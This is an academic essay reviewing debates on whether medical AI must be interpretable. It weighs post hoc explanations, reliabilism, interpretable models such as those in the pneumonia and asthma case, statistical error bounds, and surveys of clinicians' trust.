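Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a hospital can't solve the problem of opacity by adding a post hoc explanation to an accurate black box. Suppose a neural network labels a mole as melanoma, and a second program reports that the mole's size, shape and colour led to the label. The doctor now has a reason she can understand, but she can rely on it only if the second program describes the network correctly. That program may have ignored a variable that mattered, and she can't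 follow how it works either. A third program that explained the second would raise the same doubt.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because if a good record can justify trust in a black box, it can also justify trust in an explainer that nobody can follow. Researchers could establish that record by building test networks whose workings they already know, running the explainer on them and counting how often it is right. The practical question is therefore how well current explainers perform, and the sceptics have a stronger case there.

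In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) warn specifically about post hoc explanations. These often come from a simple function that imitates the black box's outputs, while the black box still makes the decisions. According to the trade publication HealthExec, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the black box better. For example, an imitation might agree with a sepsis model on 95 of 100 patients. For the other five, it would explain a recommendation that the model did not make. Even when the two agree, the imitation might attribute the recommendation to a high lactate reading when the model had based it on how often doctors ordered the test.

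They also object that changing a few pixels in an image can change the explanation, which would make a doctor doubt the tool. They don't expect explanations to settle who is accountable for a mistake either, because a system may contain several black boxes and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also advise against making explainability a requirement for clinical use, and they describe ways explanations can fail for individual patients. People usually want explanations as a sign that a model is sound, and Ghassemi and colleagues regard thorough validation, inside and outside the institution that built the model, as a more direct way to find out. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists instability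 and limited fidelity to the underlying model among the failings of current explanation methods.

None of this counts against interpretable models, which need no second program. Babic and colleagues even prefer them for some decisions, such as who gets dialysis when there are more patients than machines. They would use an interpretable model there even if it were less accurate, because the procedure has to be fair. London's argument applies to interpretable models only where they are less accurate than the black box.

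Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical reason to expect a cost. Let A be the set of all algorithms that could do a task, E the explainable ones among them, and P(f) the performance of an algorithm f. Then:

max{P(f) : f ∈ E} ≤ max{P(f) : f ∈ A}

The best explainable algorithm can't be more accurate than the best algorithm overall, because it is one of the candidates in A, but it could be equally accurate. The inequality also compares the best algorithms that could exist, whereas a hospital chooses between the ones that developers have found. With only a few thousand records, searching a larger set can easily produce a worse model, because more of the candidates will fit the records by luck. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can control this by testing on held-back data. That helps developers notice a bad model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find a better one. Whether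 requiring explainability reduces accuracy should be measured for each task.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma propose basing trust on evidence from outside the algorithm. Their framework, computational reliabilism, extends reliabilism to computer programs that yield trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, an imaginary system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting that a given dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

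The formal version compares a reliable system with a lucky one. Suppose two programs have each recommended the right dose for 20 patients, one because it is reliable and the other by chance. The next result from the reliable program is more likely to be right. The definition doesn't tell a hospital which program it has bought, so the framework depends on a list of reliability indicators, which Durán had earlier drawn up with Nico Formanek for computer simulations:

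- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data. The designers of a sepsis tool might first run it on simulated patients whose best treatment they know, and then check its predictions against real outcomes.
- **Robustness analysis.** This tests whether a result reflects the world or a quirk of the model. If sorting patients into 700 states instead of 750 reversed the advice to start a vasopressor, the advice would probably be a quirk.
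- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** A method that has worked in many earlier systems deserves more confidence than a new one.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because medicine relies on it heavily and because reliability varies between institutions. They note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

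They also say that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action. A program might correctly detect a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby, and doctors could still disagree about what to do. Some would think it safer to give antibiotics at once, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If the risk is 20%, treating 100 such babies immediately means giving 80 of them drugs they did not need, and waiting means that 20 start treatment later.

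Patients also differ in what they want, and some would choose less suffering over a longer life. Durán and Jongsma therefore think a system should rank several suitable treatments instead of naming only the most effective, and that the doctor should discuss them with the patient. The doctor has to be able to explain what the treatments involve, but doesn't need to explain how the algorithm works.

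### The commentaries and the reply

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on the paper. In one of them, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) doubt that reliability and values separate so neatly. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and a doctor and patient who can't examine its reasoning may never discover them. The AI Clinician has an assumption of this kind, because its final reward depends only on whether the patient lives or dies and gives no separate weight to lasting kidney damage. Its designers published the reward, so a doctor could learn about it without an explanation of any individual recommendation. Values that a program absorbs from past treatment decisions would be much harder to find.

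Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma say their framework does not require transparency, but elsewhere in the paper call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, summarises their position as requiring transparency. If that reading is right, Durán and Jongsma's paper is a much weaker defence of black boxes than its title suggests.

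Véliz and colleagues also object that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable when conditions change. They imagine one that correctly rates cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but five years later the algorithm still recommends surgery that people from that area don't need. The mistake is hard to see because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it, not the indicators on the list. London also asks for trials, so this objection is weaker against his version of the argument.

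They are also wary of the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin always works the same way, whereas people decide how an algorithm works, and many algorithms change as they receive new data. These differences weaken London's analogy but don't defeat it, because a hospital could freeze a model and treat each update as a new product. But even a frozen model can become unreliable when the patient population changes, as the factory example shows.

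In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. This implies that transparency is not strictly necessary, although they don't withdraw the sentence that suggests otherwise. They stress that the list of indicators is open. Replying to a commentary by Thomas Grote, they accept that the list could include a measure of a system's uncertainty, but they agree with him that such a measure cannot establish trust by itself. A conformal set is such a measure, so on their account a statistical constraint is one piece of evidence among several.

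The open list of reliability indicators answers the complaint that the framework is too rigid, and it leaves room for randomised trials. But Durán and Jongsma don't rank the indicators or say how much evidence is enough. One hospital could cite the framework to accept a sepsis tool because experts like it and its designers validated it on old records, while another could cite the framework to refuse the same tool for lack of a trial.

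In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang welcomes the potential of these algorithms but warns that blind deference to them would be neither feasible nor responsible. The reply to Lang agrees that doctors should not also have to be programmers, but says they should at least understand the input data and its quality, judge whether an output is reasonable, and notice when their own skills are declining.

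### The comparison with clinical guidelines

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics, and instead compare black-box software with clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations are based on expert opinion alone, and doctors use them anyway, weighing each one against what they know about the patient. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat unexplained advice from software in the same way.

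The comparison is a good reminder that using advice does not mean obeying it. It is less convincing as evidence for Blackman and Veerapen's claim that guidelines are "black boxes in their own right", because a recommendation can lack supporting evidence and still come with reasons. A doctor who disagrees with a guideline on fluids can read the committee's argument and decide that it doesn't apply to a patient with heart failure. The comparison also sets a low standard of evidence. London would accept a black box because tests had shown that it works, and half of these recommendations lack that evidence.

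Blackman and Veerapen also answer critics who say that trials of software transfer poorly to new settings. One critic they quote describes a model that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that clear information about how developers built and tested a model would expose this kind of weakness better than explanations of its outputs. This is plausible for the lighting problem, since a doctor who knew the test conditions could anticipate it, but it requires developers to have recorded the detail that turns out to matter.

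They defend black boxes only when a doctor reviews the advice, because a patient must be able to question and appeal a decision. Yet they also cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this finding against the claim that explanations help doctors correct errors, but it is just as much of a problem for their own reliance on the doctor's review.

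### From tested accuracy to a proven bound

The arguments so far concern systems that have done well in tests. A statistically derived safety constraint adds a mathematically proven limit. This is stronger evidence than a good average test result because the limit accounts for luck in which cases were tested, and the designer has to set it in advance.

A bound also fits London's demand that hospitals use a system only for validated tasks, because designers can't calculate one without specifying the task, the error and the patients. For example, a conformal set for the source of an infection doesn't support a choice of vasopressor dose. The guardian in Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning helps show where a system stops being dependable by marking the limits of the patient records. It can't replace tests on other data sets, because the same blood pressure and urine output might call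 for different treatment in a hospital whose patients have more kidney disease.

London's history of failed theories is a reason to be careful with proofs. A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true, and some of these, such as the assumption that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their choices, are themselves untested theories about hospitals. The case for radical mastectomy was also reasonable if one accepted its theory of how cancer returns. A harm limit could likewise fail because of a false premise even if the mathematics is correct, so by London's standard someone has to check it on new patients.

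Prospective trials are the requirement that statistically derived safety constraints are furthest from meeting. A Seldonian algorithm usually compares a new policy with existing care through off-policy evaluation alone. Conformal policy learning can use data from a randomised trial, but that trial tests the treatment rather than the decision-support system. Neither method measures what happens when a doctor sees the recommendation but gives only half the dose.

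Continued audit is also not part of the proof, although a bound makes it easier by providing a number to check. If a hospital later confirms the source of infection in 200 patients, sets with 90% coverage should have missed it in about 20. Forty misses would be a clear warning that the patients had changed or that the calibration set was unrepresentative. The vasopressor recommendation has no confirmed answer, so the hospital would need a trial comparing similar groups of patients treated with and without the system.

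## The case that interpretability cannot be given up

Tests can miss a fault when the test records contain the same fault. The standard example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

### The asthma rule

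The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted measurements. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

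A third method, which learns if-then rules, had produced a rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

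The researchers inferred, without seeing it directly, that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern, because they were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have known to look for it. The logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see its asthma weight and change it.

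Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They fitted an interpretable model that is more flexible than logistic regression:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a score (the log odds), and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as temperature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair, such as age and cancer. A doctor can read a number off each graph and add the numbers up. For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, so if nothing else changes, the score rises to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least about 23%.

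This model learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason, and researchers on the original project had not recognised either problem. An expert can delete or redraw such a graph. Redrawing it takes some guesswork, because records of patients who nearly all received intensive care provide little evidence of how they would have fared without it.

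In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients would be unsafe to use, even with an AUC of 0.95, until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### London's reply

London draws a different lesson from the example. The records show how likely patients were to die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and under that care patients with asthma did die less often. A hospital could properly use such a model to find patients who do badly despite standard treatment, but not to decide who needs treatment, because that is a causal question. London adds that if the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He again proposes restricting a model to the decisions it has been tested on.

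London is right about the cause of the error, but his remedy works only if somebody notices that the model predicts something other than what the doctor needs to know. Suppose a woman with asthma arrives with pneumonia, and the model estimates her risk of death at 3%. Her doctor takes this as her risk if she is sent home, but it is her risk after intensive care. London's rule forbids using the model this way, and she would be safe in a hospital that followed it. But the project had set out to build a tool for this very decision. Its data recorded the outcome the researchers wanted to predict, and the neural networks had the best test scores, so neither the data nor the scores revealed the mismatch. The researchers saw it because they could read the asthma rule.

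London also asks for a prospective trial before adoption. A trial might have exposed the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home. The group would have been so small that a few extra deaths could have gone unnoticed.

An interpretable model helps only if its readers recognise a mistake. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous, but the 1990s team missed the problems with chest pain and lung disease. A hospital could also get this benefit without using an interpretable model on patients. It could train one on the same records as an inspection tool, correct the faults it finds, and then use the black box. This would catch faults that both models share but miss any that only the black box had learned, which is what the researchers feared about the networks.

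A bound on average error would not have revealed the asthma fault. Suppose the designers had calibrated a conformal set on past patients, with "dies" and "survives" as the possible answers. The model predicted that patients with asthma would survive, and most of them had, so by this measure it was right about them. Checking them separately would have given the same result. The guarantee would have failed only after the hospital began sending such patients home, because new patients would no longer have received the care that the calibration patients had.

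A limit on overall deaths would have done little better. Imagine 1,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 50 have asthma. Two of the 50 would die if sent to intensive care, and ten if sent home. A tool that sends all 50 home causes eight more deaths but raises the overall death rate by only 0.8 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 points, so a Seldonian test could easily miss the change.

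The AI Clinician's frequent-action rule, which excludes rare treatments, would have had a better chance of preventing this harm. If doctors hardly ever sent patients with asthma home, the rule would have stopped the system from recommending it, even if nobody understood why doctors avoided it. This only works if the system recommends treatments and assigns patients with asthma to a separate state. Still, a limit on what a system may recommend can prevent a harm that a limit on its prediction errors would allow.

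### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

London's main objection to interpretable models is that they may miss cases that a black box would catch. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She says complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, if the data are carefully prepared. She is more cautious about images, but thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

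Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple ones. The asthma case suggests how the same process of finding and correcting errors could work in medicine.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a model of three if-then rules. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the rules use only age, sex and past offences, yet the two had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model can be needlessly elaborate, but doesn't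 test simple models against complex machine-learned ones.

To find short lists of rules, Rudin's group searches for the model f that minimises this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size(f)

The size is the number of rules, and λ is how much accuracy the designer will give up to remove one. With λ at 0.01, twelve rules that misclassify 10% of cases score 0.22, and five rules that misclassify 14% score 0.19, so the algorithm selects the five for their lower score. The five rules make more errors on the training data, but not necessarily on new patients, because the other seven may have fitted quirks of the records. The search is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take much more effort and expertise to build.

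Caruana and colleagues provide more direct medical evidence. The table gives AUCs for their additive model and some alternatives. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small decision trees, which makes them hard to follow.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
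| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model matches or beats the black boxes on both tasks. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. The readmission model is harder to interpret because it has over 4,000 terms, more than anyone could study, so its designers show the few that contribute most to a given patient's risk.

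Recent results are less decisive. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compares logistic regression with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, on 2,353 intensive-care stays. XGBoost had the higher AUC (0.855 against 0.823), but the margins of error overlap widely. On a second measure, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags go on to die, logistic regression scored slightly higher (0.345 against 0.332). Only 191 patients died, too few to show which model is better.

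*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) tested six families of models on emergency and critical-care data and found no simple relationship between complexity and performance. That supports Rudin's view that a more complex model isn't automatically better. However, the strong performers it highlights, XGBoost and large pretrained models, are not interpretable. It recommends choosing a model separately for each dataset.

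These results support Rudin's claim that the conflict is not inevitable. They don't show that every black box can be matched by an interpretable model, and they all concern predictions, not treatment recommendations like those of a sepsis policy.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. London could accept either proposal, since neither would make a hospital give up accuracy and miss more patients as a result. A hospital that used an interpretable model could also keep a statistical constraint, since split conformal prediction works with both kinds of model.

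### From test results to patients

A more accurate black box may still not benefit patients. Accuracy tests measure only the model, but patients' outcomes also depend on what clinicians do with its advice. Some philosophers have therefore turned London's phrase against him, arguing that always putting accuracy first can also be a "lethal prejudice".

Defenders of interpretability point out that clinicians do not always want the most accurate system. Carrie Cai and colleagues found that pathologists disagreed about what an AI system was for. Some wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. Knowing why the system picked an area may matter more for the second use.

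Clinicians may also ignore a system they can't understand. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. In the hospital imagined earlier, a simple score detected 800 cases of sepsis a year and a black box detected 860. If doctors acted on 95% of the score's correct alerts but only 85% of the black box's, they would treat 760 patients a year using the score and 731 using the black box. They would treat more patients using the black box only if they acted on more than about 88% of its correct alerts.

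These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on what the real ones are. The argument also gives designers a reason to consider clinicians' preferences without showing that those preferences are sound. Training might reduce the aversion with no loss of accuracy. Interpretability can also hinder users. In one experiment, people were worse at spotting large mistakes when they could see how a simple model worked.

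Rudin's argument from outside information is harder to answer with training. Doctors often have information that the model lacks, and they have to combine it with the model's advice. For example, a patient may have retained more fluid than her records show. If the doctor can see that the model counts only recorded fluid, he knows to adjust its advice downwards. Otherwise, he might overlook a problem that the model leaves out or correct for one that it already takes into account.

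Rudin adds that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff enter 130 items by hand with a 1% error rate per item, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Hospital software that reads measurements directly from the chart would avoid many of these errors.

A bound on the model's errors can't show whether doctors will use the model well. A hospital could instead set a limit on harm to patients whose doctors use the system, and test it in a trial. The trial would settle whether doctors' aversion to the model cancels out the gain in accuracy, but a doctor still wouldn't know whether the model had already counted the fluid.

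### Consent, accountability and public reason

Some arguments for interpretability concern what doctors and hospitals owe the person affected, so they would hold even if black-box systems produced better results on average.

A patient who consents to a treatment should understand what it is likely to do and what the alternatives are. Some writers fear that unexplained advice will bring back paternalism, because neither the patient nor her doctor can question the reasons behind it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes this worry seriously but doubts that explaining individual outputs to patients is the solution, because they would have to interpret charts and statistical summaries. He would rather patients learn how the system works in general, from their doctor or a consent form. That explanation could include a statistical constraint. A patient can understand that about one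 in 20 of a system's answers is wrong and ask what happens in those cases.

Accountability is harder when a system doesn't explain its advice. Suppose the doctor follows the advice to start a vasopressor and the patient dies of a disturbed heart rhythm. At the case review, she can show that the hospital had approved the system and that its harm rate was within the limit. Her colleagues can check whether she used it on the right kind of patient, but they can't judge whether the advice was reasonable, as they could if a consultant had given it. Rudin sees the same problem with companies, because one that profits from a model does not necessarily answer for its individual predictions. Someone is still accountable for the limit itself, because a person chose 5% rather than 2% and can be asked why.

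The public-reason argument is the most ambitious of the three. It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who exercise power over others must justify it with reasons those others could accept as fellow citizens. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* sets out Jocelyn Maclure's version and then argues against it. Maclure contends that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

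Maclure answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that people don't reason alone. A judge may not know what moved her, but the court makes her state reasons, and a higher court can test them on appeal. These institutions make up for the opacity of individual minds. Maclure thinks nothing comparable exists for opaque algorithms, because nobody can translate their code into reasons that a citizen could assess.

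*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that medicine already has institutions where officials can give reasons for allowing a new tool, and others can challenge those reasons, without anyone knowing how the tool works inside. Before a doctor uses a tool under professional standards, it may have to pass an ethics board, clinical trials, a safety review and a decision on public funding. The paper concedes that some tools escape some of these checks, but it recommends strengthening the checks rather than banning opaque tools, and it defends at least the lower-risk ones.

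This reply works for the decision to allow a tool, and a statistical constraint strengthens it because citizens can debate an error limit before anyone applies it. The reply is less convincing when an individual contests a decision about herself. The pneumonia project aimed to save money by admitting fewer patients. A woman with asthma whom the hospital had refused a bed would learn little from hearing that the tool had passed its reviews. If she heard that the hospital had counted her asthma as protective, she could rightly object. According to the paper, even rationing decisions do not require strong explainability, but this case suggests that a right of appeal is much less useful without it.

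### Grote's intermediate view

Grote considers opacity bad only when it gets in the way of something medicine needs. He identifies two such needs: a model should work outside the setting where it was trained, and doctors should make good decisions with its help.

Neural networks tend to learn shortcuts that fail in a new setting. DeGrave and colleagues examined models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays and found that many relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent this. Developers could train on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading details from the images. But medical datasets are usually small, and there are too many possible shortcuts to remove them all, so developers need a way to see what a model has learned. An error bound wouldn't replace that inspection,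 because a shortcut can work well on calibration images from the same hospital as the training images.

Grote distinguishes two kinds of tool for joint decisions between a doctor and a model. One is about as accurate as the doctor, such as a model that provides a second reading of mammograms. The other is far better than any doctor, such as a model that predicts kidney failure from a very large number of variables. A doctor will sometimes disagree with either, and if she doesn't know what the prediction is based on, she can't tell when to overrule it.

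These two needs lead Grote to criticise both forms of reliabilism. He thinks London relies too much on the comparison with drugs. The results of a good drug trial often carry over to other hospitals, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. He also objects that London's account leaves the doctor little to do but defer. He thinks Durán and Jongsma's list of indicators covers the right issues but is too vague to apply. He adds that a model only slightly better than a very poor one might meet their formal definition of reliability.

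Grote also doubts that a very simple model, such as a regression or a decision tree, could read images as well as a neural network, and he treats Rudin's claim as an empirical one that better black boxes could refute. He prefers what he calls moderate interpretability, in which designers build interpretable parts into a neural network. His main example is a mammography system by Barnett and colleagues. It compares a suspicious area with typical examples learned with the help of radiologists' markings, and its training penalises it for using irrelevant parts of the image. The radiologist can see which examples the system matched to the area.

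The evidence for this compromise is thin. The system's AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote says it is unclear how the system compares with an unconstrained network, or whether it reduces diagnostic errors. He admits that the line between an interpretable part and a post hoc explanation is blurred, since it may not matter much whether designers build a highlighting method into the network's last layers or place it on top. He still prefers a model that people understand fairly well and that performs steadily to one that excels in some settings and fails badly in others, and acknowledges that this preference is partly a value judgement.

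By Grote's standard, opacity would be a serious problem in a system that recommends vasopressors. Hospitals differ in their patients and practices, so the system's advice may not carry over from one hospital to another, and a doctor will often have to decide whether to overrule it. An uncertainty score like SAFER's could help her see when to be careful, but it would not show her what the advice was based on.

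## What clinicians say they need before they rely on a tool

In recent surveys and interviews, doctors and nurses usually say that they want to understand a tool's advice. They also want evidence that the tool works, and some things that neither an explanation nor a statistical constraint provides, such as the hospital's support if they follow bad advice.

### Understanding and reliability

The study closest to the sepsis example comes from Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

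Darla and colleagues think the gap between the two figures suggests that trust depends on transparency and not on an assumption that AI is reliable. But the first figure concerns what would raise trust, and the second concerns AI as it is now. An explanation or a good trial might win over clinicians who doubt today's tools, but none of the statements in the survey results covers whether a trial would persuade them. When asked what mattered for adoption, 88% of respondents rated positive patient outcomes highly, and 81% rated clear recommendations highly. The median answer on reliability was the neutral midpoint, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that everyone else thinks AI is unreliable.

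The sample is a further reason for caution. Only 22 of the 57 participants had used AI in clinical work. They volunteered through mailing lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many others saw the invitation and did not respond. With so few people, the true figure behind the 47% could plausibly be between 35% and 60%. Several of the researchers also work on a trial of the fluid alert that they showed as mock-ups in the interviews.

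Three quarters of the respondents would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Yet five interviewees who talked through a case of septic shock were more open to AI for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor than for the first, routine steps. Clinicians may most want help with the decisions for which they trust AI least, but five people are too few to establish this, and the survey gives it little support. When asked to pick desirable uses of AI from a list, 41 respondents chose antibiotic selection and only 18 chose vasopressor management.

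### When the tool and the clinician disagree

Clinicians have most reason to ask for an explanation when they would have decided differently from the tool. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The staff thought aloud while using a mock-up that rated each patient's risk of viral failure, which is when treatment no longer controls the virus. They then gave interviews.

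One participant, who distrusted AI and thought it was "being rushed out too fast", would still consider a tool after a period of using it alongside normal practice. Another would open the explanation only if the tool's rating differed from their own. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians want more transparency when a tool disagrees with them, but they quote only one person in support of this. Nobody in the study faced a real disagreement, because the researchers had made up the risk ratings and told the participants so.

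The preference is understandable, since reading an explanation of advice a doctor already agrees with takes time and rarely changes what she does. But if she and the system both rely on a chart that omits retained fluid, both may recommend giving more fluid, and she would have no reason to open the explanation that might have alerted her to the omission.

Trying a tool in parallel has limits too. If its advice is wrong for 10% of patients, a doctor who compares it with her own judgement on 20 patients has a 12% chance of seeing no mistakes, even if she can recognise every one. In sepsis, she often can't recognise them. A calibration set with hundreds of confirmed cases gives a much better estimate of the error rate.

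Explanations can also disagree with each other. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed them two cases, each with post hoc explanations from two methods. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign. In the other, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

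The participants were mostly untroubled by conflicting explanations. One doctor remarked that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, and six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which the prediction was correct. In practice, a doctor doesn't know whether the prediction is correct, and conflicting explanations might be her only hint that it isn't. The study shows that clinicians will put up with a poor explanation of good advice, but it didn't test how they would react if the advice were bad.

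Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, and most participants had used only simpler decision-support systems without AI. The finding is therefore based on clinicians' predictions of how they would feel later.

### Guidance and uncertainty

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about how to use an output and what to do next.

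This is awkward for designers of statistical constraints, because a coverage figure is the sort of information the experts favoured, but a hospital can turn it into guidance. If a conformal set for the source of an infection contains both the lungs and the urinary tract, the hospital might instruct clinicians to test for infection in both before narrowing the antibiotics.

Clinicians can mistake an explanation of a prediction for guidance on what to treat. In the HIV study, one clinician said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, they would fix that first. The mock-up's explanations came from LIME, a post hoc method that highlights the inputs that most influenced an individual prediction. LIME doesn't estimate how much the patient's risk would fall if someone arranged transport, which is a causal question like the one the pneumonia model got wrong about asthma.

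Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of display in a Danish study, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. They interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online psychiatry clinic. The psychologists tried out a model on four invented patients, and it suggested which of four disorders to treat. For each disorder, the screen showed a shape whose position gave the estimated probability and whose width gave the model's uncertainty. The model produced these shapes by making each prediction 100 times with a random 5% of the network switched off.

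The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but generally read the shapes correctly. One would have sent a case to the whole team if the shapes overlapped too much. They still wanted evidence that the model was valid, which the researchers had not given them. The study concludes that the tool should warn users when not to trust it. The shapes can't reliably give this warning, because a model can give nearly the same wrong answer 100 times. The shapes also lack the coverage guarantee that conformal sets have.

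### Trust, acceptance and reliance

These studies often use "trust" to mean several things. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. It helps to distinguish trust from acceptance, the willingness to have a tool in one's daily work. A nurse at Emory who said "I only trust AI 50%" still accepted it as a source to weigh against her own reasoning.

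Trust doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance, since a clinician who trusts a tool may also follow its bad advice. One radiologist in Thailand worried that new graduates trust AI outputs without question. She was among the eleven radiologists and ten AI experts whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed about software for reading chest X-rays in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026).

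Clinicians also say they trust a tool more when it agrees with them. Agreement is good evidence only if the clinician and the tool make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of them picks the better of two treatments 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If they are always misled by the same gaps in the chart, they agree every time and are still right only 80% of the time. One of the Danish psychologists noticed that the model's agreement had increased her trust, and then saw the problem: "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

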